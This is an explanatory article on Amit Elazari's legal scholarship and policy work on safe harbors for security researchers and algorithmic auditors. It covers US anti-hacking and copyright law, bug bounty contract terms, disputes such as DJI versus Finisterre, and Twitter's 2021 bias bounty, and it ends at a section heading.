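# Amit Elazari on legal safe harbors for security and AI research

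## Elazari's career and the laws that put researchers at risk

Amit Elazari, who has also published as Amit Elazari Bar On, is a legal scholar and policy executive who works on the legal position of security researchers, people who look for flaws in computer systems that others built. Much of their work is good-faith research, done to find and report flaws with no intent to harm, steal or extort. But their techniques are largely the same as those of criminal intruders, and US anti-hacking law distinguishes poorly between the two groups. Elazari's remedy is the safe harbor, a promise or rule that shields conduct from legal action if it meets stated conditions. She sought safe harbors first in the contracts that companies offer to researchers, and later in a copyright exemption for people who test AI systems.

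### From Berkeley to Intel and OpenPolicy

Elazari studied law and business at IDC in Israel and practised law there before starting a doctorate at Berkeley Law in California. By July 2017 she was presenting a survey of the contract terms that hackers accept when they look for security flaws in return for money, and she previewed it in a guest article for Tripwire, a security company. In 2018 Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity gave her a grant for further work in this area. According to the speaker biography in InfoconDB's *Dr. Amit Elazari*, that work was about private ordering, which means rules that private parties, rather than legislatures or courts, make through contracts and markets. That August, while still a doctoral candidate and already teaching in Berkeley's Legal Studies programme, she gave the talk *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* (Elazari Bar On, 2018) at a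 USENIX conference in Baltimore.

Elazari earned her doctorate and joined the chipmaker Intel some time in the next four years. She had done both by 26 April 2022, the date of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center seminar *Bug Bounties & Bridge-Building* (2022), when she was a director of global cybersecurity policy at Intel and a lecturer at Berkeley's School of Information. Her biography for an April 2023 talk, on RSA Conference's *Dr. Amit Elazari* page, lists her as Intel's head of cybersecurity policy and chair of the cybersecurity committee of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies.

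Little of Elazari's work at Intel is publicly documented beyond her job titles and a few talks. At Stanford, she discussed whether bug bounties could be used for the social harms of algorithms as well as for security flaws. Camille François, who had co-written a report on the question, and Alex Rice, a founder of the bounty company HackerOne, spoke alongside her. In an undated SC Magazine podcast, *Policy Momentum in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, she covered proposed rules on flaw reporting, incident response and connected products, and what they would mean for researchers. Neither appearance shows what she changed at Intel or what the company told governments at her urging.

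Elazari had left Intel by late September 2023. The biography printed with her *Policy Intelligence* (2023) refers to her work there in the past tense and names her as co-founder and chief executive of OpenPolicy. The other co-founder is the engineer David Uzan, its chief technology officer, according to The Org's *David Uzan*. OpenPolicy uses AI software to track proposed regulation and gathers smaller technology firms into coalitions that approach governments together. Elazari described this as levelling the playing field in SiliconANGLE's *How one AI-powered platform is leveling the playing field for government policy* (2024). OpenPolicy is also a commercial service, and she pointed out that a firm that sees a rule coming can design its product for it.

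### Bug bounties and disclosure policies

An organisation that wants outsiders to report flaws publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out where to send reports, which systems people may test and what they can expect in return. A bug bounty programme also pays researchers for the flaws they find. The researcher looks for a flaw within the programme's stated scope and reports it in enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it. If they confirm the flaw, the company repairs it and pays the researcher, usually more for a more serious one. Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run the programme. The usual expectation is coordinated disclosure. Intel's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a version in which nobody makes a flaw public until a remedy is available.

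Bug bounties predate the web. In 1983 the makers of the VRTX operating system offered a Volkswagen Beetle (a "bug") or $1,000 to anyone who found a bug in the system. In the slides for *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, Elazari compared that offer with 2018 figures: more than $30 million paid out through HackerOne's roughly 800 programmes, and more than $9 million by Google alone. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had alleged in many cases that a company was breaking the law if it lacked an adequate process for receiving researchers' reports. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) credit bounties with contributing significantly to security at technology firms over the past decade, though they write from inside Google, which runs one of the large programmes.

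System owners can also use a disclosure policy to give strangers legal permission to attack their systems, a function that is easy to miss when the focus is on money.

### What the CFAA and Section 1201 forbid

Permission matters because of the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. The provision that most concerns researchers makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed the access one has, and thereby obtain information from it. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and the basic offence requires neither damage nor a bad motive. So a researcher who tries a factory-set password on a company's server, opens one customer record to confirm that the flaw is real, and reports it the same afternoon has arguably committed this offence.

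Congress never defined "without authorization", so the courts have had to. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, judges ask whether the person had received permission, and they treat bypassing a username and password requirement as the standard example of unauthorized access. A 2025 opinion reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in the case of *United States v. Sullivan* collects these readings. They work well enough for a company's server but less well when researchers take apart a device they own. The owner can presumably authorize access, but *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) points out that Congress did not specify whose authorization counts, which leaves a manufacturer some room to argue that its own does.

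Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA. Private parties can also sue if they have lost at least $5,000, and that loss can include the cost of dealing with a reported vulnerability. A company can therefore sue the person who reported a flaw in its system based on what it spent fixing that flaw.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, restricts the same conduct through copyright law. It forbids anyone without the copyright owner's authority to bypass a technological protection measure, meaning a lock, such as encryption or a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had films and music in mind, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban extends to the code inside a car, an insulin pump or a voting machine. On the plain text, bypassing the lock violates the law even if no illegal copying follows. A separate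 ban covers making and distributing tools for bypassing locks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, but prosecutors can act only against wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The statute has an exception for security testing, but it requires the system owner's authorization and compliance with the CFAA.

Researchers also face legal risk from the terms of service and licence agreements that users click through. If a company's terms forbid reverse engineering, the practice of taking a program apart to learn how it works, the company can sue a researcher for breach of contract, though copyright law overrides such clauses in some cases. The same terms can also help a company build a CFAA claim. For example, if a company forbids customers to share their log-in details with outside services, and an outsider's automated tool logs in with a customer's consent and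 password, the company can argue that the customer had no right to grant access. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* treats this as a common use of such terms. A private document that nobody negotiated can therefore help determine whether someone has broken a criminal statute.

### Elazari's argument and the evidence of deterrence

Elazari starts from that dependence on permission. Researchers can remove almost none of the legal danger alone, but a system's owner can remove most of it with a few written sentences. Her survey of bounty terms found that companies often left those sentences out even when they invited hackers in. In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (Elazari, 2018), she called the anti-hacking laws "murky and overbroad" and described bounty contracts as an alternative regime that industry had built alongside them. She considered the contracts a real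 advance, but found that their terms often shifted liability onto the hacker. A researcher in that position may decide to leave the system alone, keep quiet about a flaw, or publish it anonymously without warning the company. Each of these choices leaves users worse off than a private report would.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because there is usually no record of research that nobody did. In her slides, Elazari relies on a 2015 survey of 414 security researchers by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Sixty per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. In practice, 92% said they generally did take part in some form of coordinated disclosure, and when researchers departed from it, they mostly blamed poor communication. However, the survey probably missed people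 whom the law had already driven out of the field.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation that had already set out the legal issues in a white paper, CDT (2017), asked researchers how they behaved in practice. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams interviewed researchers, twenty of them according to Vumetric's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* (2018). Half named the CFAA as a primary source of risk, and more than half of those said they avoided some or all research that might fall under it. Nearly half mentioned the DMCA, and some had avoided devices with access controls because of it. The sample is small, and the CFAA finding rests on at least six of the twenty, but the researchers were describing choices they had made.

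In April 2018, more than fifty experts and advocates, including the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, signed the statement *Support for Security Research* (2018). They warned that fear of "legal retribution" made researchers hesitate to report flaws and encouraged them to publish anonymously instead of coordinating disclosure. Elazari did not sign the statement but quoted it at length in her slides. Its evidence is mostly the testimony of well-placed people. The signatories also cited two lawsuits. River City Media had sued a researcher who investigated a publicly accessible spam server, and the password company Keeper had sued a journalist over an article about a vulnerability. The Keeper suit was for defamation, so no reform of the CFAA or the DMCA would have prevented it.

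*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) is the fullest account. It draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers who had advised many more. Researchers described projects they had abandoned and whole areas they avoided. Some were "stockpiling" flaws they were afraid to report, and one had turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted to buy the collection. Others carried on regardless. The study is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. Participants named contract law, which Elazari had focused on eight years earlier, as a source of risk by far the most often, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA.

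### What the law has fixed since

Copyright law changed first, before Elazari had published her criticism. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201. Since 2015 one of them has covered good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, and it was later extended to systems whose owners agree to the testing. In a filing during the next review, CDT called it a "protective legal umbrella". Early versions applied only if the research broke no other law, so a dispute under the CFAA could also remove the copyright protection. The Librarian dropped that condition in 2021 and renewed the exemption in 2024. But the exemption lapses in 2027 unless renewed, gives no defence against a CFAA or contract claim, and leaves the ban on distributing tools in place. Because of that ban, a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF asked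 legislators to let people provide and use such tools for good-faith research. Researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that the exemption did not always settle their worries.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a licence plate database for a bribe. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court overturned his conviction, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by looking at permitted files for a bad reason. This rejected the broadest theory, under which any misuse of a system that a person may lawfully enter could become a federal crime. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can, which was the more important question for researchers. Marketplace's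 *good faith hackers get a break from the government* (2022) traces the later change in charging policy to the case.

In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Of all the changes, this comes closest to what Elazari wanted from the law, because it depends on the purpose and manner of the testing, even when the owner has not given permission. It is also the easiest to undo, since a later administration can withdraw it. Defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not restrain state prosecutors or companies that sue. Proposals for firmer protection go back years. Etcovitch and van der Merwe (2018), in *Coming in from the Cold*, proposed a safe harbor from both the CFAA and Section 1201 of the DMCA, and New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (2021) called for clear, permanent exemptions.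 In July 2026 Pisaniello and colleagues were still describing a temporary exemption and protections that often rested on nonbinding guidance.

None of this addressed Elazari's complaint that companies invite research but leave the legal risk with the researcher. The courts have since made the timing of a company's permission more important. In 2016 hackers used stolen keys to download the names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people from Uber's cloud storage. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, helped to arrange a $100,000 payment and a non-disclosure agreement that recast the theft as research under the company's bug bounty. A jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. On appeal he argued that the agreement had authorized the hackers after the fact. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that authorization is judged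 as of the time of access (the opinion is reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands.

*A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that people who find a flaw first and get permission later may now face prosecution. Uber's hackers don't resemble good-faith researchers, but the rule on timing applies regardless of motive, so the concern is fair for anyone who comes across a flaw at a company with no disclosure policy. The ruling helps researchers who work under an existing policy. The judges observed that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also revoke it retroactively and make an authorized test a crime. In a footnote, they left undecided whether a bug bounty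 can authorize access under the CFAA even when permission comes first, because nobody in the case had raised the question.

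## How bug bounty contracts can expose or protect researchers

Elazari's approach assumes that a company can make hacking lawful by agreeing to it in advance, a question the Ninth Circuit left undecided. The alternative regime described in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, published in final form in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Rewired*, rested on form contracts, which one side drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. Companies had used these contracts to invite more than 120,000 hackers to find flaws and sell them to the system's owner instead of on the black market. Elazari thought the bug bounty market could not have sustained itself without the contracts.

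Elazari objected that hackers have no say in the terms of bug bounties. A hacker who joins one may have to accept the platform's general terms, the programme's own policy and the licence agreement of the product under test, and nobody drafts these on the hacker's behalf. In her conference slides, she called this a potential agency problem, meaning that the parties who set the rules have different legal and economic interests from the people who bear the risk. The company wants to hear about flaws without giving up its right to sue, and the platform depends on the company's business.

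### What the survey of terms found

Elazari's evidence came from reading the contracts. In a Tripwire article previewing her 2017 BSidesLV talk, *Hacking the Law*, she described a survey of "tens of bug bounty legal terms", and by August 2018 she had read "hundreds". She didn't say in either place exactly how many programmes she covered or how she chose them. The survey is therefore good evidence that large companies used certain clauses, but weaker evidence of how common those clauses were.

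In her slides, Elazari cited one proper count, by computer scientists who later worked with her. In January 2016 they examined 77 policies on HackerOne and found that 17 (22%) included a promise not to take legal action against researchers. She classed that promise as only a partial safe harbor, because a company can promise not to sue without saying that it permits the researchers' access.

Companies usually described the technical scope of their programmes clearly, stating which websites and apps people could test and by what methods. They were much vaguer about the legal scope, and often left it out. Two kinds of clause made this worse. The first required hackers to comply with all applicable laws, and Elazari listed Twitter, Yahoo, Google and NetGear among the companies that used it. A company that demands compliance with the CFAA but withholds authorization sets a condition that the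 hacker cannot meet.

The other clause applied the company's ordinary licence agreement to people it had invited to break its software. Some programmes treated submitting a bug as acceptance of that agreement. Elazari quoted the antivirus company AVG's agreement, which prohibited reverse engineering and any attempt to defeat security measures. A researcher would breach such an agreement by doing what the bounty terms invited. She also found legal terms that companies had placed several links deep, so a hacker might never learn that the two documents conflicted.

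### The dispute between DJI and Kevin Finisterre

Elazari's favourite example was the Chinese drone maker DJI. In late August 2017, DJI announced a bug bounty of $100 to $30,000 in a one-page press release that didn't say which of its systems people could test. Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, found that DJI had left secret keys in source code on the public code-hosting site GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program*, some of the keys opened cloud storage that held customers' flight logs, passports and driving licences. To judge how serious the leak was, Finisterre searched the data for military and government addresses and found flight logs from sensitive locations.

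DJI told Finisterre that his report had earned the maximum $30,000, but that he had to sign an agreement before being paid. He objected that the draft gave researchers no protection, restricted his speech and put his right to work at risk. During negotiations, DJI's lawyers sent him an unsigned letter that raised the CFAA and said he had entered a system outside the bounty. CyberScoop's *How DJI fumbled its bug bounty program and created a PR nightmare* reports that a DJI representative had approved such activity by email several weeks earlier. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account on 16 November. DJI published its first public rules around the same time.

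DJI gave a different account. In its first statement, DJI (2017) called Finisterre a "hacker" who had refused standard terms and threatened the company. On 22 November, it acknowledged in The Next Web's *Researcher informs drone maker DJI about bugs, gets called a 'hacker'* (2017) that it had warned him in a draft letter about unauthorized use of the data. Three days later, DJI (2017) denied threatening him or requiring his silence. It said that he had kept negotiating for two weeks after the letter, that the last draft of the terms would have let him publish after 90 days, and that it had paid almost a dozen other researchers without trouble.

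Some of DJI's response deserves consideration. Finisterre had accessed private customer data, and security professionals disagreed about whether he should have. He also worked for a company that made counter-drone equipment, though he said the research was independent. DJI's distinction between a warning and a threat is harder to accept, since a researcher who receives a letter about a federal hacking statute has to call a lawyer either way. Finisterre did, and his lawyers told him the agreement was extremely risky.

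Finisterre tested DJI's systems under a bug bounty programme that had no published rules, with only an email to show that he had permission. His dispute with DJI is evidence of what happens when a company invites hackers before it has written any terms. The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* instead presents it as proof that signing a bounty agreement gives no legal protection, but Finisterre never signed one. DJI later wrote terms, and by August 2018 Elazari could show her audience a DJI policy that granted limited "authorized access" under the CFAA and waived copyright claims against people who followed the rules.

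### One standard wording

Elazari's remedy built on a framework that the Justice Department published in 2017 for organisations setting up disclosure programmes. The department advised them to describe permitted and forbidden conduct in plain language, and it suggested three commitments. The organisation would not sue or call the police over accidental, good-faith breaches of its policy. It would treat conduct within the policy as "authorized" under the CFAA. If someone else took legal action against a researcher who had followed the policy, it would tell the public or the court that the researcher had complied. In her slides, Elazari added the DMCA and state anti-hacking laws to the second commitment, because a researcher with permission under the CFAA alone could still face a copyright claim for the same test.

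The framework was only advice, and each company still had to write its own policy. Elazari wanted all companies to use the same text. Her model was Creative Commons, whose small set of standard copyright licences lets people reuse a photograph or a song without studying a new contract each time. She published draft clauses through a project called *#legalbugbounty*, where she argued that standard wording would have several benefits. Hackers who had read it once would recognise it everywhere, which matters to people who work across dozens of programmes. They would also notice when a company had left it out, which would be a warning. Companies would have less drafting to do, since most of them have much the same legal concerns. Hackers could also compare programmes by their legal terms, and companies would have a reason to improve those terms.

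These arguments are sensible, but they depend on why companies had left the wording out. Bugcrowd's (2018) press release for the launch of disclose.io quotes Elazari as saying that the omission was usually unintentional. If so, a free template solves most of the problem. But a company that wants to keep the option of suing will not adopt even a free template, and then only pressure from hackers or regulators can help. The template also saves only some of the drafting work, because Elazari was not admitted to practise law in the United States and told anyone who used her clauses to consult a lawyer.

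In her January 2018 talk *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) urged hackers to unite and negotiate for better terms, as people in other industries do. She told The Parallax that platforms could not force their clients to change, but that the best hunters would affect the whole market if they refused to work without a safe harbor.

Bugcrowd and Elazari announced disclose.io on 2 August 2018 to put the standard into practice. It combined #legalbugbounty with earlier drafts by Bugcrowd, the law firm CipherLaw and the file-storage company Dropbox. The drafters tried to make the terms legally complete but still readable for people with no legal training or with English as a second language, and to protect programme owners as well as researchers. A company that displayed the disclose.io logo committed itself to a set of core terms. It also had to define its programme's scope, name an official channel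 for reports and publish a disclosure policy. DJI, by contrast, had launched its bounty without a defined scope or clear rules.

### GitHub's safe harbor, clause by clause

GitHub's safe harbor for its own bug bounty, for instance, covers both of Elazari's additions to the Justice Department's text: the DMCA and the California anti-hacking statute she had named as an example.

GitHub first promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. Private companies don't bring criminal charges in the United States, so the promise not to pursue criminal action adds little, but the promise not to notify the police matters. GitHub alone decides whether a violation was in good faith, and it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked first.

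In the next clause, GitHub says it considers research that follows the policy to be "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and other computer-use laws. This protects researchers more than a promise not to sue, which restrains only the company that makes it. Elazari insisted on the word "authorized" because it also bears on whether the researcher committed an offence. A prosecutor who brings a charge of access without authorization would have to explain away the owner's written permission. A court could still decide that a bounty policy does not authorize access in the sense of the statute.

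GitHub waives any DMCA claim against a researcher for bypassing the technical locks it uses to protect the applications in scope. As the copyright owner, GitHub can lift the Section 1201 ban by consenting. It can consent only for itself, so if an application contains another company's locked software, that company keeps its claim.

GitHub then deals with the contradiction that Elazari had found in AVG's terms. If its site policies forbid something that the bounty allows, GitHub waives those restrictions only for the research. Elazari's own template achieved the same result by stating that the bounty terms prevail over the user agreement if the two conflict. GitHub also tells researchers to comply with all applicable laws, an instruction she had criticised elsewhere, but it does much less harm here because GitHub also authorizes the research.

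The longest part concerns third parties, and much of it lists the limits of GitHub's protection. GitHub cannot authorize tests on another company's systems or stop that company from suing, and it will not pay for a researcher's defence. However, it shares the content of a report with an affected company only after telling the researcher and getting the company's written commitment not to take legal action. It also needs the researcher's written permission before it reveals their name. If someone else sues or prosecutes a researcher who followed the policy, GitHub will make it known that the researcher complied, though it warns that a court could order it to hand over information.

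This gap matters in practice because few online services run entirely on their owner's equipment. A researcher testing one company's website may reach a cloud host or a payment processor without noticing. Elazari wanted companies and platforms to get permission from those suppliers in advance and write it into every policy. GitHub instead leaves it to researchers to contact the third party before they start. A company also cannot bind the government. Its permission may weaken a prosecutor's case, but the prosecutor still decides whether to bring charges, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy limiting prosecution covers only federal charges under the CFAA.

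### How far the wording spread

In April 2018, The Parallax reported that Elazari had counted four programmes with safe harbor terms in line with the Justice Department's framework. By the launch of disclose.io in August, Bugcrowd put the number of companies with such terms that also addressed the DMCA at around 18, and Elazari, in a post for the same launch, put it at around 19. HackerOne and Bugcrowd together listed more than 1,500 programmes at the time, so the adopters made up little more than 1% of the market.

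In 2020 the head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a binding directive requiring federal agencies to develop and publish disclosure policies. Private companies were under no such order, and many had no policy to which they could add a safe harbor. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that 80% of the 500 largest US companies had no disclosure programme. It puts the number of programmes on the two largest platforms at about 3,300 worldwide, compared with more than 10,000 software publishers in the United States. In 2024 Elazari still described adoption as limited.

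### How much bug hunters care about legal risk

Elazari co-wrote that study, which offers a test of her idea that hackers would reward companies for better terms. In 2019 the researchers asked 56 bug hunters to list what affected their participation, and reduced the answers to 54 factors. They then had 159 hunters rate each factor on a seven-point scale. Finally, they interviewed 24 people from the two surveys, for 43 minutes on average.

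For each pair of factors, they looked at which one a person had rated higher, and used a statistical model to give each factor a worth, written π. They did not average the ratings because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". The estimated probability that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>). The worths are comparable only within a group of factors.

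| Group of factors | Top factor (worth) | Legal factor (worth) | Rank of legal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a programme | Scope (0.156) | Safe harbor (0.098) | 5th of 15 |
| Benefits of bug hunting | Money (0.191) | Safe harbor (0.118) | 4th of 10 |
| Challenges of bug hunting | Poor responsiveness (0.130) | Legal threats (0.028) | 15th of 16 |

When hunters choose a programme, the model gives scope a 61% chance of outranking a safe harbor. Rewards, the table of payments for each type of bug, and familiarity with the technology also ranked above a safe harbor, which ranked above the programme's reputation. The gap is wider among the challenges, where slow or missing replies outrank legal threats 82% of the time. Disappointment with the company's response to a report ranked second.

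Hunters value protection from lawsuits but hardly worry about them, perhaps because those who hunt mostly in programmes with a safe harbor have less to fear. One interviewee assumed that every HackerOne programme had one and saw no need to check. Akgul and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but could not, who may include people deterred by the law. Pisaniello and colleagues, who interviewed a broader range of security researchers, heard much more about legal fear.

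The interviews give Elazari's market theory some support. Sixteen of the 24 hunters said that bounties without a safe harbor were risky, and six said they would not consider a bounty without one. Those six are the kind of hunters she had hoped to mobilise. Four others would rule out only companies that had sued hunters before, and five did not find a safe harbor essential. The interviewers did not ask everyone every question, so these numbers can't be read as shares of all hunters.

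The first survey gives Elazari's argument less support. When asked what they considered in choosing a programme, 36 of the 56 hunters mentioned the reward and 28 the scope, but only four mentioned a safe harbor. Respondents rated it fairly highly when prompted, which suggests that most did not have it in mind when they picked their targets. A company that paid well and offered plenty to test could therefore leave it out and lose few hunters. Standard wording and a visible logo might make the omission easier to notice, as Elazari had argued, but the study did not test that.

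At the launch of disclose.io, Elazari asked whether hackers should wait "(endlessly)" for legal reform, and proposed using contracts instead. Five years later, she and her co-authors pointed to proposals for legislation that would give any good-faith researcher a safe harbor. They called the effort worthwhile because such legislation would also apply to companies that had never offered a safe harbor themselves.

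## The proposal to pay for reports of biased algorithms

The safe harbors in bug bounties cover people who look for security flaws. In May 2018, a few months before disclose.io launched, Elazari Bar On argued in Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that companies should offer similar terms to people who test algorithms for discrimination. In these tests, called algorithmic audits, an outsider examines how an automated system treats different people or inputs. She wrote that auditors had already uncovered bias and deception at companies such as Uber, Booking.com, Google and Facebook. They faced much the same anti-hacking laws as security researchers, but no company was offering them contracts or rewards.

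Her remedy was the "algorithmic bug bounty". A company would invite outsiders to look for "bias bugs" and deceptive behaviour in its systems, authorise the testing by contract, and reward useful reports with money or public credit. Ordinary users could report problems alongside trained auditors. Elazari wanted many people to take part because of Linus's law, a programmers' saying that any bug is easy to find if enough people look. Small and mid-sized firms would need help to run such programmes, so she expected intermediaries to emerge, as HackerOne and Bugcrowd had in security.

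Elazari admitted that this market would take years to build and suggested two easier ways to begin. A company could accept reports without paying for them, as many do under a vulnerability disclosure policy, or it could run a private programme for a few invited researchers. For a university researcher who already has a salary, permission to do the research could matter more than payment.

### Why an audit breaks a website's terms

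Civil rights investigators have long used paired testing, in which two people who differ in only one legally protected trait apply for the same job or home. Online auditors do the same with invented users. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes two plans for such audits in detail.

Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios wanted to know whether property websites showed different homes to people of different races. They were writing a program to create bots, each of which would build several artificial profiles, known as sock puppets. The bots would browse in ways associated with a particular race while searching for homes. The researchers would scrape the listings (record them automatically) and compare what each profile saw.

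Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson planned to study hiring websites. They would collect demographic data from randomly selected real profiles, then pose as employers and record how the site ranked candidates. They would also invent job seekers who differed in race, gender or other traits and have them apply for invented jobs. The researchers would use the job titles to warn real people not to apply, and would delete everything afterwards.

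All the hiring sites in the second study banned sock puppets, and most banned automated collection. Some websites also required advance permission for research or restricted what visitors could say about the site. Elazari quoted three of Facebook's terms in the slides for *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (Elazari, 2018), a talk she gave in Baltimore that August. The terms barred users from collecting information by automated means without permission, giving false personal information, or opening more than one personal account. An auditor who compares invented users on Facebook would probably break all three. Elazari listed legal safe harbors as part of the answer, along with large-scale outside auditing and training for the auditors.

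### The Sandvig case

The four professors and First Look Media Works, the publisher of The Intercept, sued the US Attorney General in June 2016, before anyone had tried to prosecute them. They argued that the Justice Department's reading of the CFAA made their research a crime because the research broke websites' terms of service, and that this violated their right to free speech. The government replied that the plaintiffs faced no real threat of prosecution.

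The court's first major ruling came on 30 March 2018, about two months before Elazari's article. The judge decided that the CFAA did not cover most of the planned work, because scraping a public page only used information that the researchers were entitled to see, and a bot only did faster what a person could do by hand. The law did cover Mislove and Wilson's plan to open fictitious accounts on job sites, because an account gave access to information that other visitors could not see. The judge let their free speech claim over that plan go ahead.

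Elazari cited the decision as evidence that sock puppets (invented accounts) and scraping raise legal difficulties. This was fair for sock puppets, but the ruling had removed much of the criminal risk of scraping, at least in that court. A website could still object to scraping under its contract.

The researchers' evidence about deterrence was mixed. They had already done some work of this kind and testified that they did not personally fear prosecution for it. But Mislove said the risk to his students weighed heavily on him when he considered future projects. A senior Justice Department official did not expect such a prosecution but would not rule one out.

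In March 2020 the same judge went further, holding in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. On his reading, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password that checks whether the user is entitled to enter. Someone who signs up under an invented name and logs in with that account's password has not done so. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give people poor warning that they may be committing a crime. He also objected that the government's reading would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime. Since the research was legal under his own reading, he dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question.

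According to ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), a case page kept by the researchers' lawyers, the researchers appealed even though they had won, because one trial judge's opinion did not bind other courts and no order prevented a prosecution. They then asked for a delay while the Supreme Court considered *Van Buren*, and dropped the appeal after that decision in June 2021. The ACLU treats *Van Buren* as confirming its victory, which is a little generous, since the decision did not settle the effect of contract terms.

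Auditors therefore had much less reason to fear prosecution after the case, but companies still had several ways to stop them. The judge noted in the 2020 opinion that breaking a site's terms could still have civil consequences. In a footnote, the judge left undecided whether a cease-and-desist letter could withdraw permission to visit a public website, after which further visits might violate the CFAA. Elazari had mentioned such letters among the risks to auditors. Her proposal was still useful after *Sandvig* because a company that authorises an audit in writing removes both problems for its own site.

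### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

Twitter ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Since 2018, the company had used an algorithm to predict which part of a photograph people would look at first, and had cropped images around that part. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, showed that the algorithm favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of users then ran their own tests. Twitter's researchers later confirmed that the algorithm tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men, and the company began to phase it out in May 2021.

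Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, then asked outsiders to find what the team had missed. Under the rules in Twitter's (2021) announcement, anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants received the model and the code that produced the crops, and had to support their findings with numbers and a qualitative argument. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three entries, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalizable. The prizes totaled $7,000, less than a quarter of what DJI had offered for a single serious security flaw.

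About 32 entries arrived, most of them in the last few hours. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He used another model to generate realistic faces with different features and checked which ones Twitter's algorithm favoured. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the algorithm favoured people who looked young and slim, with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. The runners-up, HALT AI, found that it sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or dark skin and people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, in third place, showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Another entrant found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin.

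These were real discoveries, made within a week and for very little money. They covered much more than race and gender, the focus of Twitter's own study. But the contest avoided the legal problem that had prompted Elazari's proposal. Twitter gave entrants the code, so they didn't need to create fake accounts or scrape data. Twitter also kept the contest separate from its permanent security bounty, where staff would close any report of bias as "Not Applicable".

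Neither Twitter's announcement nor the press accounts credit Elazari. Twitter cited the research and hacker communities in general as its example. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) traces the idea to Chowdhury's visit to the DEF CON hacking conference three years earlier. That would have been in the summer of 2018, a few months after Elazari's article, but none of these accounts shows that Chowdhury had read it.

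### Why companies have less reason to pay

Elazari conceded from the start that the comparison with security had a weakness, because it would take years for laws and society to make a "bias bug" as costly to a company as a massive data breach. Until then, a company may lose little by ignoring biased results, and paying people to find them produces evidence against it.

Twitter's experience supports this. The contest could go ahead partly because the code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets, and because senior executives supported it. Twitter was also phasing out the algorithm. Even so, the headlines focused on the flaws in Twitter's product. In security, a company can usually fix a flaw before the public hears of it, but Twitter announced its winners two days after entries closed. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme and acknowledged that this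 would take a lot of investment.

Kulynych raised the related problem that many algorithmic harms come from a system's design, not from a mistake. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because the company wants more engagement, it is working as intended, and the company has no "bug" it wants to fix. Bounties are therefore best suited to harms that embarrass the company or that it did not mean to cause. He still thought quick, imperfect reports had an advantage over academic papers, since software could do harm for years while researchers gathered rigorous proof.

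### Whether anyone can score bias

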